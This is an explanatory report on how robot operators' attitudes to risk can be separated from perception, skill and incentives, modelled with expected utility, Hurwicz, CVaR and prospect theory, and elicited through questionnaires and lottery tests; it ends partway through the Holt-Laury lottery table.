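# Measuring and modelling human operators' risk attitudes in supervisory control of robots

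## What an operator's attitude to risk is, and why a robot's designers want to know it

A robot operator's risk attitude is how they trade a better average result against a worse possible one, given what they believe the chances to be. It matters most when people send robots into places too dangerous to enter and have to decide before they know enough. For example, a rescue team at a chemical or radioactive site may have some robots that inspect and others that do the work, such as putting out a fire, all directed by an operator at a safe distance. The operator does not know how much work there is to do inside. They can order another inspection, which takes time, or send the working robot now and find out. After another inspection, they face the same choice again.

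Vilisov (2017), in *Risk Proneness Estimation Method Developed in Relation to the Decision Taker*, uses this situation to describe two kinds of operator. A very cautious one may keep inspecting for a long time and send no working robot at all. A risk-taking one may send several at once, and only later inspection shows whether that was right. Vilisov worked with simulated decisions and no real operators, so these descriptions are illustrations rather than findings. Delay does matter in real rescues, though. Fabian and von Stryk (2025), in *Hector UI*, point out that getting a fire under control or shoring up a building before people can go in takes hours that rescuers cannot spare, and that teams use robots partly to avoid that wait. An operator who keeps the robot outside while collecting more information loses some of the time it was meant to save.

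### Between the joystick and full autonomy

The rescue operator practises supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for one or more partly automatic machines, watches them and intervenes, without steering every movement. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, compared this to a human supervisor directing a subordinate. The person gives the machine goals, constraints, plans and orders. The machine does the task using its own sensing and reports its progress and difficulties. One control station can serve many machines.

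In direct teleoperation, the operator commands the robot's movements, usually with a joystick or gamepad. Robotics began with this kind of control. *Human–Robot Interaction* (Sheridan, 2016) traces the field's development from hand-controlled arms that handled nuclear waste to the wide range of robots that people now supervise.

How much the supervisor does varies widely. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), the robot moves to its next step only after the operator validates the last one. The operator can also have the robot repeat the step or take manual control. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), the operator looks at an object and confirms it by hand as the target, and the arm then grasps it. Fabian and von Stryk's rescue robots can run a whole mission while the operator monitors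 the mission, pauses or stops it, and answers questions such as whether a shape on the camera is a victim. According to *Attune* (2026), a paper on robot operators' attention, some operators of mature systems monitor camera feeds continuously and others step in only after an alert. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remote driving over rough ground, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe four modes from direct teleoperation to supervised autonomy. They treat these as points on a continuum because real systems often mix them.

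A fully autonomous robot needs no operator during the task. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) compared teleoperation, shared control and full automation on three construction tasks, and results improved with each step toward full automation. However, the tests took place in a laboratory, under conditions that the researchers had calibrated and defined in advance, unlike those in a damaged chemical plant.

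These differences affect how an operator's caution can be measured. An operator using a joystick shows caution through thousands of small corrections of speed and clearance. Under supervisory control, the operator shows it in a few separate decisions (send, wait, approve, stop). These are easy to describe as choices between options, but a single mission may yield only one or two. In a fully autonomous robot, the caution is that of whoever fixed the risk setting, the parameter that determines how cautious the planner's output is.

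### Four reasons for holding a robot back

A cautious decision is not yet evidence of a cautious attitude. A small calculation shows why. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, gave operators a simulated search-and-rescue mission with a simple score: one point for every token that the robots carried out of a building, minus one point for every robot still inside when time ran out. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a robot has an 80% chance of coming out with a token and a 20% chance of never coming out. Sending it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points on average, and keeping it outside is worth nothing. Anyone who cares only about the average sends it. Here are four operators who don't:

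- One believes that the chance of losing the robot is 60%. On that belief sending it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points.
- One judges the building correctly but is slow at guiding robots out, and so really does lose 60% of them. The average is again −0.2.
- One works under orders that count a lost robot as five points. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 × 5, which also comes to −0.2.
- One accepts the 80%, has the skill, faces the one-point penalty and knows that the average is 0.6, but holds the robot back because the possible loss weighs more heavily with them than the likely gain.

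The command log looks the same in all four cases, but only the last operator held the robot back because of a risk attitude. The other three did so because of their risk perception (what a person believes about how likely and how bad the outcomes are), skill, or incentives.

Aviation researchers have studied the difference between risk perception and risk attitude for longer than roboticists have. Hunter (2002), in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, treats inaccurate perception and high tolerance as separate sources of bad decisions. A pilot may fly into a storm because inaccurate perception led them to ignore or misread signs of the hazard, or because high tolerance led them to choose a course that exposed them to it needlessly.

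Evidence from outside aviation suggests that perception can account for much of what looks like attitude. In *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) asked students how likely they were to take part in risky activities in five areas of life, including finance, health and recreation. They found that differences in apparent risk taking went with differences in how risky and how beneficial the students thought the activities were, not with differences in their attitude to the risk they perceived. DRDC (2009), a Canadian defence research report on the same scale, therefore distinguishes "conventional" risk attitude, which is how willing a person appears to be to take risks, from perceived-risk attitude, which is how willing they are once their own view of the danger is accounted for. The second matches the definition at the start. The balance may well be different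 for a rescue operator at a control station than for students answering questions about gambling. But anyone who infers attitude directly from behaviour is assuming that perception has no effect, even though it explained more of the differences among these students than attitude did.

Asking operators what they believe about risk is better than inferring it from their experience. *The link between attitude, risk perception, experience and behaviour*, a study of Australian general aviation pilots, found that older pilots and those with more flight hours were no better at perceiving the risks in a situation than younger or less experienced pilots, although earlier American research had found the opposite.

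Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied how skill affects robot supervision in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to drive to. Novices intervened earlier than the others, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a more conservative approach. Estimating risk attitude from timing alone would have classed the novices as cautious people without accounting for their lack of skill.

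The participants' own explanations suggest instead that the novices lacked knowledge about the robot. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while the more experienced participants knew that it often frees itself and gave it time. After the novices intervened, the robot did not cover a significantly larger area than it did without help. The novices were not timid either. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the people in between, though only 19 of the 27 participants gave a rating. The difference in timing is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because the analysis treated 108 missions as independent observations when they came from only 27 people, five of them experienced.

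Incentives are the easiest of the four causes to overlook, because the experimenter or employer sets them and then forgets them. In a second study by Crandall and colleagues, the software recommended which robot to attend to next, and one participant decided he didn't need to follow the recommendations because the penalty for ignoring them was not severe. He might have seemed more careful under a harsher penalty. Knecht and Frazier (2015), in *Pilots' Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance Using Graphical Risk-Proxy Gradients*, addressed this by including both the risk and the motive for accepting it in their test for pilots. The risk was significant damage to the aircraft, and the motive included the cost of fuel. Tests that measure risk perception and risk tolerance separately build on the same idea.

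### What the estimate is for

The least demanding use of an operator's risk attitude is prediction. A planner can predict whether the operator will approve a route from past behaviour alone, as long as the operator's beliefs, skill and orders stay the same, which they seldom do for long. Crandall and colleagues' model of operator performance failed after a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive and cut the average visual search time from 20 seconds to 15. If such a small change can make a forecast wrong, a new camera or a new penalty for lost robots certainly can. An estimate of attitude is more likely to remain valid after such a change if the model accounts for beliefs, skill and orders separately.

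Designers also want to fit advice to the person who receives it. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, built software that suggests routes and speeds to people driving off-road vehicles remotely, which is teleoperation rather than supervisory control. They argue that the route an algorithm rates best may be unacceptable to a risk-averse operator, and that such mismatches reduce trust until the operator rejects the automation. Their drivers reported less workload with the advice than without it (22.2 against 34.7 on a standard questionnaire), but this comparison doesn't show that matching the advice to the driver's preference caused the reduction.

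Operators do disregard advice, however. When Crandall and colleagues only highlighted the recommended robots, operators' selections agreed with the recommendations about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% when the software displayed no recommendations. Nine of the twelve participants did not consider the recommendations ideal or important. The software did not try to match its recommendations to operators' risk attitudes, and it has yet to be shown that doing so would have persuaded more of them.

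Copying an operator's attitude to risk is more ambitious. Vilisov proposes estimating the risk level of an operator whose decisions have proved effective, having experts approve it, and then putting it into advisory software or the robot's control software. Separating the causes matters most here, because the robot will be given the number without the circumstances that produced it. Vilisov also makes the substantial assumption that an experienced operator's decisions are good.

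Finally, an employer may want the estimate to help choose or train operators. Practice at reading weather helps a pilot who misjudges a storm, but one who judges it correctly and flies in anyway needs some other kind of help. The same is true of robot operators. Fabian and von Stryk expect more and more of them to lack a strong background in robotics, so the demand for training is likely to grow.

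### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the operator at the contaminated site keeps ordering inspections because the camera picture is poor. A designer mistakes this for a cautious attitude and sets the advisory software to match. After the team buys a better camera, the software still recommends one more inspection because it is set for a cautious operator, and the working robot waits outside while the fire spreads.

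The opposite mistake, overestimating how much risk operators accept, can lead to lost robots. In Crandall and colleagues' first study, sixteen people ran missions with two, four, six and eight robots. The number of tokens they collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots they lost kept rising with team size. With eight robots, they could have left two outside, and three people did. Most sent in more robots than they could manage and had to order some out empty-handed in the last minute, when many could no longer get out in time. A designer who saw only the losses might conclude that these operators accept a high risk to their robots, and might build a planner that accepts it too.

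Crandall and colleagues put the losses down to errors in allocating attention, and their own model supports that reading. By its calculation, a better order of work would have brought in more than one extra token per mission with less than half the losses, and it remained the best order the model could find whether robots were worth more than tokens or less. So the lost robots were not the price of a higher yield, and no attitude to risk explains them. (The calculation was too hopeful. When twelve people later worked with software that imposed this order, their scores did not improve.)

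### How much evidence there is, and the order of work

Few studies have looked at robot operators directly, and most of those have a few dozen participants or fewer. Crandall and colleagues had 16 people in their first study and 12 in their second, who were students and young researchers new to the simulator. Jiang and colleagues recruited 27 staff and doctoral students, and Meng and colleagues had 15 participants. Only Meng and colleagues set out to measure a preference for caution; the others recorded what people did. In their survey, Feng and colleagues criticise models of whether ground is passable for ignoring the operator, and they turn to research on drivers for individual differences in risk preference. Much of this report also relies on research on drivers, as well as on pilots and on risk preference in general. None of these groups is a perfect substitute for robot operators. A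 pilot who misjudges a storm is in physical danger, whereas a robot operator risks losing the machine and perhaps the people it was meant to reach.

Estimating an operator's attitude to risk starts with choosing a formal model, because a caution score of 0.7 means nothing until a formula defines what the 0.7 multiplies. The next step is to measure the attitude, either by elicitation (asking questions, or setting choices designed for the purpose) or by working back from decisions the operator has already made, as Vilisov does with a numerical decision tree of the inspect-or-send choice. Somebody then has to check whether the same person gets roughly the same number on another day and by another method. It makes sense to build the number into advice or control software only after that check, and a person with the authority to do so has to approve the level of risk it sets before the robot goes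 out.

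## Choosing a formal model of the attitude

A formal model of risk attitude is a formula that scores each option, with a parameter that sets how heavily bad outcomes count. An operator who fits the model chooses the option with the highest score. Researchers use several such formulas, which need different information and can give different results for the same operator. Applying each formula to the same choice shows where they differ.

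Vilisov's decision tree contains a convenient choice. An inspection has found a lot of work at the site, but the amount may change before a working robot gets there. Holding the robot back yields 4 in every case. Sending it yields 0, 4, 7 or 10, depending on how much work it finds (the units could be the area of fire it puts out). The probabilities are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the average from sending is

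0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.3

A risk-neutral operator considers only the average and therefore sends the robot. The average is only slightly above 4, so even mild risk aversion can reverse the decision.

### Expected utility

Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of how much each outcome is worth to the person:

score = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, with u(x) = x^r

The parameter r represents the operator's risk attitude. When r = 1, the score is the plain average. When r is below 1, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the operator accepts a lower average in exchange for less risk. When r is above 1, the operator seeks risk. The formula needs a probability for every outcome, and this version of u needs outcomes of zero or more. If the aim is to separate risk attitude from risk perception, the probabilities should be the ones the operator believes.

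At r = 0.5, the score for sending is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2.65 + 0.1 × 3.16 = 1.71 and the score for holding is 2, so the operator holds. At r = 0.9, the scores are 3.57 for sending and 3.48 for holding, so the operator sends. The two scores are equal at r ≈ 0.85.

*Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (Vaidanis, Stavrou and Kountouris, 2026) lists the four axioms of expected utility theory. The first is that a person can compare any two options. The second is that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The third is that when they rank three options, some probabilistic mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to them as the middle one. The fourth is that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Anyone whose choices satisfy all four axioms behaves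 as if maximising an expected utility.

### The Hurwicz criterion

The Hurwicz criterion scores an option by its worst and best outcomes alone:

score = λ × worst + (1 − λ) × best

The caution weight λ runs from 0 (extreme optimism) to 1 (extreme caution). The score for sending is λ × 0 + (1 − λ) × 10, which exceeds 4 when λ is below 0.6. The formula doesn't include the probabilities, which Vilisov used only to simulate what the robots would find.

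*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the study of such rules to a 1951 discussion paper by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which Kenneth Arrow later helped to tidy up. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 2011, the version now online) sets out to characterise complete ignorance, where the result of an action depends on a state of the world about which the person knows nothing. One argument for looking only at the best and worst outcomes is that someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to count "a large fire" as one case rather than two (large in the east wing, large in the west wing). The number of cases with a given outcome therefore can't matter, which rules out averaging over the cases.

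A drawback of the Hurwicz criterion is that very different options can get the same score. Suppose one robot would earn 10 in nine situations out of ten and 0 in the other, while a second would earn 0 in nine and 10 in one. Their Hurwicz scores are identical for every λ. Gaspars-Wieloch warns that the criterion gives illogical results in some cases and proposes two modifications, which combine it with Laplace's rule of treating all situations as equally likely. They need an extra parameter for how wide a range of payoffs counts as relatively good or bad.

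The criterion also has no fixed neutral point, so a λ of 0.5 doesn't mean "neutral towards risk". In this choice, λ = 0.57 reproduces the average of 4.3. If the probabilities of 0 and 10 were swapped, the average would be 6.3 and the matching λ would be 0.37.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over a chosen worst share of outcomes. To calculate it, line up the outcomes from worst to best, take them until their probabilities add up to the share α, and average what you have taken. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an equivalent formula for discrete outcomes:

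CVaR = the largest value, over all t, of t − (1/α) × average of max(t − x, 0)

At α = 1 the score is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst outcome. For the robot, the worst 30% of outcomes average 0, the worst 60% average (0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 4)/0.6 = 2, and the worst 90% average 3.3/0.9 = 3.67. When α is above 0.9, the average also includes part of the 10, and the score is (3.3 + 10(α − 0.9))/α. This equals 4 at α = 0.95, so an operator sends the robot only if they average over more than the worst 95% of outcomes.

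Robot software usually uses the other end of the scale. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the share as a user-defined level, typically a small value such as 0.1. At 0.1, sending the robot in scores 0, and the robot stays outside.

The definition of α varies, so anyone copying a setting from one program to another should check which definition each uses. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), α = 0.9 refers to the worst 10% of outcomes, because the formula divides by 1 − α. Under Gagne and Dayan's definition, the same value refers to the worst 90%.

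### Prospect theory, and regret theory in brief

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily and distort probabilities. The value of an outcome x, with reference point R, is

v(x) = (x − R)^a for a gain, and −L × (R − x)^b for a loss

and the score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by a decision weight. Besides the probabilities, the formula needs the reference point, which nobody can observe directly. In the simplest version a = b = 1 and the weights are the true probabilities, so that loss aversion L is the only parameter.

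Suppose that the operator takes the 4 from holding back as the reference point. Holding then scores 0. Sending brings a gain of 3 with probability 0.3, a gain of 6 with probability 0.1 and a loss of 4 with probability 0.3:

0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 − L × 0.3 × 4 = 1.5 − 1.2L

This is positive if L is below 1.25. But with the reference point at 0, no outcome is a loss, so L drops out of the calculation and every operator sends. An estimate of L therefore can't be interpreted without its reference point.

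The full version replaces the straight lines with curves. The original theory distorted each probability separately, but *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) distorts cumulative probabilities. Its weighting function is W(p) = p^c/(p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with separate values of c for gains and losses. The best outcome gets the weight W(0.1), and the next best gets W(0.4) − W(0.1). *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parameter values as 0.88 for a and b, 2.25 for L, and 0.61 (gains) and 0.69 (losses) for c. With these, the 10% chance of the best outcome counts as 18.6% and the 30% chance of a 7 as 18.4%. The gains add up to 1.38 and the loss to 1.11 × L, so the break-even L is again about 1.25, by coincidence. At the usual L of 2.25, the operator holds the robot back under both versions. That value is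 the median of 25 graduate students, so it may not hold for other people. Papers on prospect theory often write loss aversion as λ, but a reported "λ = 2.25" can't be a caution weight, because a caution weight never exceeds 1.

Regret theory scores the difference between two options in each possible case, because choosing one means missing what the other would have brought. Jiang and Wang (2018), in *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*, applied it to a warehouse where a robot picks up an item successfully with probability p and otherwise damages it at a cost, while a human never fails but costs a fixed amount. With costs written as negative numbers, the robot's advantage is

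w(p) × Q(0 − human cost) + (1 − w(p)) × Q(damage cost − human cost)

Here w distorts the probability, and Q is an increasing function that gives equal weight to a gain and a loss of the same size. Caution comes from w and the curvature of Q, which can give large differences disproportionate weight, and not from loss aversion. To apply the theory, a modeller needs probabilities and must know which outcomes of the two options would occur together.

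### One refusal, four explanations

An operator who holds the robot back could have an r of 0.85 or less, a λ of 0.6 or more, a CVaR share of 95% or less, or an L of 1.25 or more. We can't tell which from a single refusal. The table compares one operator of each kind, all of whom hold the robot back in the original choice, under two separate changes to the site. One change swaps the probabilities of 0 and 10, and the other keeps the original probabilities but raises the best outcome from 10 to 20.

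| Model | Needs probabilities? | Sends in the original choice if | Example operator | 0 and 10 swap probabilities | Best outcome is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | r > 0.85 | r = 0.5 | Sends (2.34 against 2) | Holds (1.84 against 2) |
| Hurwicz | No | λ < 0.6 | λ = 0.65 | Holds (3.5 against 4) | Sends (7 against 4) |
| CVaR | Yes | share > 95% | share = 50% | Holds (3.8 against 4) | Holds (1.6 against 4) |
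| Prospect theory (simplest version, R = 4) | Yes | L < 1.25 | L = 2.25 | Sends (1.8 against 0) | Holds (−0.2 against 0) |

The four operators agreed about the original site but disagree about both new ones. The Hurwicz operator doesn't react when the chance of failure falls from 30% to 10%, but changes their decision when the prize is larger, even though the chance of winning it is still only 10%. The CVaR operator ignores the larger prize because it lies outside the worst half of the outcomes.

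So no table can convert a λ into an r or a CVaR share, because any conversion holds only for the choice that produced it. Labels such as "cautious" and "neutral" are also misleading. The same refusal implies a λ above the middle of its scale, which sounds cautious, and is compatible with a CVaR share of 94%, which is almost neutral.

### Six axioms for a robot's risk measure

If software is going to act on one of these formulas, it matters whether the formula can lead to absurd decisions. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose conditions that any sensible measure should meet. They imagine a certification agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot may cost in operation. The size of the deposit is the measured risk. All costs are in money, and six axioms govern the deposit:

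- **Monotonicity.** If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- **Translation invariance.** A certain extra cost of 100 raises the deposit by exactly 100.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity.** The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may succeed where the other fails.
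- **Comonotone additivity.** If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, running both earns no discount.
- **Law invariance.** Two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

CVaR, the plain average and the worst case satisfy all six, but two popular measures do not. Adding the variance to the average cost breaks monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare four equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the measure gives the second set a lower value (3.44 against 3.75), though none of its costs is lower. Value at risk, the cost that the robot exceeds with no more than a chosen probability, breaks subadditivity and doesn't account for how large the costs beyond that point are. In another of their examples, it rates a controller with a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion as better than one whose cost never exceeds 3, because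 of a difference of 0.01 elsewhere.

Majumdar and Pavone didn't test the other formulas in the table, but the robot choice shows where they fail when costs are restated as payoffs with the signs reversed. Expected utility with u(x) = x^r breaks translation invariance. If the mission earns 10 extra points whatever the operator does, then at r = 0.5 holding scores √14 = 3.742 and sending scores 3.755, so an operator who held the robot back without the bonus now sends it. Prospect theory has the same problem if the reference point stays fixed, because adding 4 to every payoff leaves no outcome below it.

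The Hurwicz criterion breaks subadditivity, except at λ = 1. Suppose one robot goes to each of two sites, and either the first finds work worth 10, the second does, or neither does. At λ = 0.7, each robot alone scores 3. The pair also scores 3, because it can never earn more than 10. The second robot therefore adds nothing to the score, even though it covers a case that the first misses. Regret theory does not fit the scheme because it compares options in pairs and does not score an option by itself.

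Majumdar and Pavone are unsure that every axiom applies in every application. Subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense for deciding which robots to send where. But for a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, it is unclear what performing the two tasks "separately" would mean.

### Describing operators and directing software

A formula can satisfy the axioms and still describe people poorly. A descriptive model should reproduce an operator's decisions, including mistakes, while a prescriptive model should produce the decisions that software ought to make. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020) had people decide how many rounds a surveillance drone should fly over each of several road junctions. Many participants chose too many or too few rounds, and some took a lucky streak as a sign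 of more luck to come. A model that predicts their decisions has to include this belief about streaks, but the drone's own planner should leave it out.

Prospect theory is the best-supported descriptive model, though the evidence for it from robotics is weaker than it looks. Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, asked 82 people at a university to choose paths through an imaginary supermarket with infectious shoppers. Prospect theory deviated least from their choices (0.2, against 0.3 for CVaR and 0.4 for expected risk). But the researchers scored CVaR by the better of two patterns of behaviour and prospect theory by the best of three, including the same two, so prospect theory could not have scored worse than CVaR.

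To test the effect of assuming the wrong model, Tung and colleagues simulated users who compared a robot's possible movements among pedestrians, and had a program learn the users' values from these comparisons. When the users followed prospect theory, a program that assumed expected utility did clearly worse than one that assumed prospect theory, probably because it could account for the users' caution only by distorting its estimate of their values. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler expected-utility program did better. Because all the users were simulated, the study shows how a mismatch affects learning but not which model fits real operators.

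Prospect theory is hard to defend as a guide for software because it overweights rare events, which is an error if the probabilities are right. The best argument for using it is that a robot may need to act as its operator expects. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) brings the theory into a standard planning framework.

The reverse is true of CVaR. As a risk measure for software, it satisfies the axioms, and its parameter has a meaning that an approver can check. If the CVaR of a safety margin over the worst 10% of outcomes is zero or more, the probability that the margin is zero or more is at least 90%. CVaR also copes with imperfect simulation. According to *RCSP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, scoring a command by its worst simulated future lets one outlier determine the score, while scoring it by the average gives bad futures too little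 weight.

CVaR can produce inconsistent decisions when one decision follows another, as when an operator faces the same choice again after each inspection. Gagne and Dayan give an example that uses CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. A plan yields 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. At the start, planning to gamble scores (0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 0.7, and planning to take the certain 0 scores 0. Once the choice arises, the gamble scores −2 and the certain result still scores 0, so the robot abandons its plan to gamble. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure step by step, which restores consistency but makes the number harder to interpret. This can also make the robot extremely cautious. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, it accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a remote chance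 of losing 5.

CVaR has mixed support as a description of people. Gagne and Dayan fitted it to 792 people in a two-stage learning task, and it fitted 40.2% of them better than a model based on averages did. Many of that 40.2% were strongly risk-averse. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues used the broader family of coherent risk measures, which satisfy the first four axioms in the list, to model ten people following an erratic car in a driving simulator. For one highly risk-averse driver, predictions improved by about 22% over a risk-neutral model.

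With any coherent risk measure, an operator's dislike of a risk can be confused with an overestimate of its probability, because every such measure is equivalent to taking the average under the most pessimistic of a set of probabilities. The car ahead of that driver braked with probability 0.3, but under the fitted model the driver acted as if the chance were between roughly 0.5 and 0.85. Singh and colleagues had not told the drivers the probabilities, so the driver may have disliked the risk of a collision or simply overestimated it, and the fitted model is consistent with both.

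Expected utility is appealing as a prescriptive model because its axioms are hard to reject and one parameter covers everything from caution to risk seeking. Majumdar and Pavone object that designers in practice adjust the utility function until the robot does what they want, which they call "cost function hacking". Expected utility also fails in many known ways to describe how people choose, and Singh and colleagues single out one that matters for rescue work. People prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour pays. No utility function can explain this preference, because it depends on whether the probabilities are known, and operators at a damaged plant seldom know them.

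The Hurwicz criterion suits decisions where the probabilities are unknown, both as a description of the operator and as a decision rule for software. It may describe an operator who thinks in terms of "what's the worst that could happen?" and could not state a probability if asked, though Vilisov tested it only on simulated decisions. For software, it is defensible only until the team has rough estimates of the probabilities, because it makes no use of them.

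Regret theory has been tried on a very small scale, both to model people's choices and to guide robots' decisions. Jiang and Wang fitted it to the choices 12 graduate students made between a robot and a human worker. In *Respect Your Emotion*, Jiang and Wang (2019) then gave ten simulated search robots the parameters of one earlier participant. When the cost of human help was low, these robots asked for it more often than robots that decided by average cost.

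### A rule for choosing

If the operator or the designer can give at least rough probabilities, a model that takes them into account is the better choice. If neither can, the Hurwicz criterion is suitable, because the other models all need probabilities. The best outcome used in the criterion must be realistic, because inflating it makes every operator's choice to hold back look more cautious than it was.

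The next consideration is whether the worst case outweighs the other outcomes. If losing the robot would end the mission or leave people without help, CVaR with a small share is the natural choice for software, and a strict worst-case rule makes sense only where no probability of failure is tolerable. If the outcomes are moderate and the decision recurs many times, expected utility is simpler and the plain average may be enough. Vaidanis and colleagues similarly assign expected utility and prospect theory to modelling how people value results, and CVaR to cases where the system must limit its worst results. They add that a designer can combine them, for instance by maximising utility subject to a CVaR limit.

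Finally, the choice of model depends on what the planner can use. A planner with a setting for the CVaR share cannot use a λ of 0.7, because one can't be converted into the other. It is therefore better to fit the planner's own formula to the operator's decisions from the start, even if another model describes them slightly better. If the estimate is only for predicting what operators will do, this restriction doesn't apply, and prospect theory is the first model to try, provided there are enough decisions to estimate its parameters. A mission that yields one or two decisions doesn't provide enough data to estimate five parameters, and allows at most the version with L alone.

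## Asking operators: questionnaires and choice tests

A test can give an operator dozens of choices in an afternoon, far more than a mission does, and its designer controls the stakes of each. Operators can describe their own attitudes to risk, choose between lotteries, or make choices set in their own line of work. Most evidence on self-description and lotteries comes from students and the general public, while most evidence on work-related choices comes from pilots.

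### Questions about oneself

The cheapest measure is a single question. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey, asks people to rate themselves from 0 to 10 on whether they generally try to avoid risks or are "fully prepared to take risks". This takes a few seconds and needs no payment. However, *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) reports that the answers explain only about 6% of the variation in people's choices between paid lotteries. That is a correlation of about 0.25, which may be enough for comparing large groups but is far too weak for adjusting software to an individual operator. The question also doesn't define risk, so one operator may think of riding a motorbike and another of taking out a mortgage.

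DOSPERT, the scale that Weber, Blais and Betz gave to students, asks about particular activities instead. The revised version in Blais and Weber (2006), *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, has 30 items in the same five areas of life. The items include bungee jumping off a tall bridge (recreational), sunbathing without sunscreen (health and safety) and keeping a wallet you found with $200 in it (ethical). Respondents rate how likely they are to do each activity from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely), according to the UBC Sauder business school's guide, *Domain Specific Risk Attitude (DoSpeRT)*.

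There are two ways to score it, and they measure different things. The 2020 scoring instructions by Frey, Duncan and Weber need only these likelihood ratings, which give a score for each domain and a general one. This measures how much risk a person appears to take. The older *Scoring Instructions for the DOSPERT Scale* (from Blais and Weber, 2006) also have people rate how risky each activity seems and how much benefit they expect from it. The tester can then fit an equation to each person's ratings:

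likelihood = constant + b × expected benefit + c × perceived risk

The coefficient c is the attitude to perceived risk. If c is −0.5, each extra point of perceived risk lowers the likelihood by half a point when the expected benefit stays the same. Separating attitude from perception requires this older method, which takes 90 ratings instead of 30.

DOSPERT has two drawbacks for robotics. First, one item is piloting a small plane, which a pilot will rate as extremely likely whatever their attitude to risk, and none of the sample items resembles deciding whether to send a machine into a burning building. Second, the scale's web page, *DOSPERT scale*, allows academic use without permission but prohibits commercial use, so a robot manufacturer can't simply adopt it.

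Pilots' descriptions of themselves can be a poor guide to how they fly. Ebrahim, Molesworth and Molloy (2023), in *Understanding Risk-Taking Propensity*, gave 17 pilots several personality and risk scales and then had them fly low in a simulator. Two of the scales together accounted for 64% of the differences in how low the pilots flew, but the pilots who scored as more risk-taking flew higher, which is the more cautious choice. With so few pilots and so many scales, this result may well be due to chance. Still, the study gives employers no reason to trust such scales when choosing operators.

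### The ten-row lottery list

Economists usually prefer to watch people choose between gambles. The best-known test, from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), has ten rows, each offering a choice between two lotteries. Option A, the safer one, pays $2.00 or $1.60, while option B, the riskier one, pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last.

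The last column of the table translates the results into r, the exponent in u(x) = x^r from the previous section. (Holt and Laury use the letter r for one minus this exponent, so their published values need converting.)

| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Average of A | Average of B | r if this is the last safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | above 1.95 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | 1.49 to 1.95 |
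| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | 1.15 to 1.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.32 to 0.59 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | −0.37 to 0.03 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | below −0.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | none (A is simply worse) |

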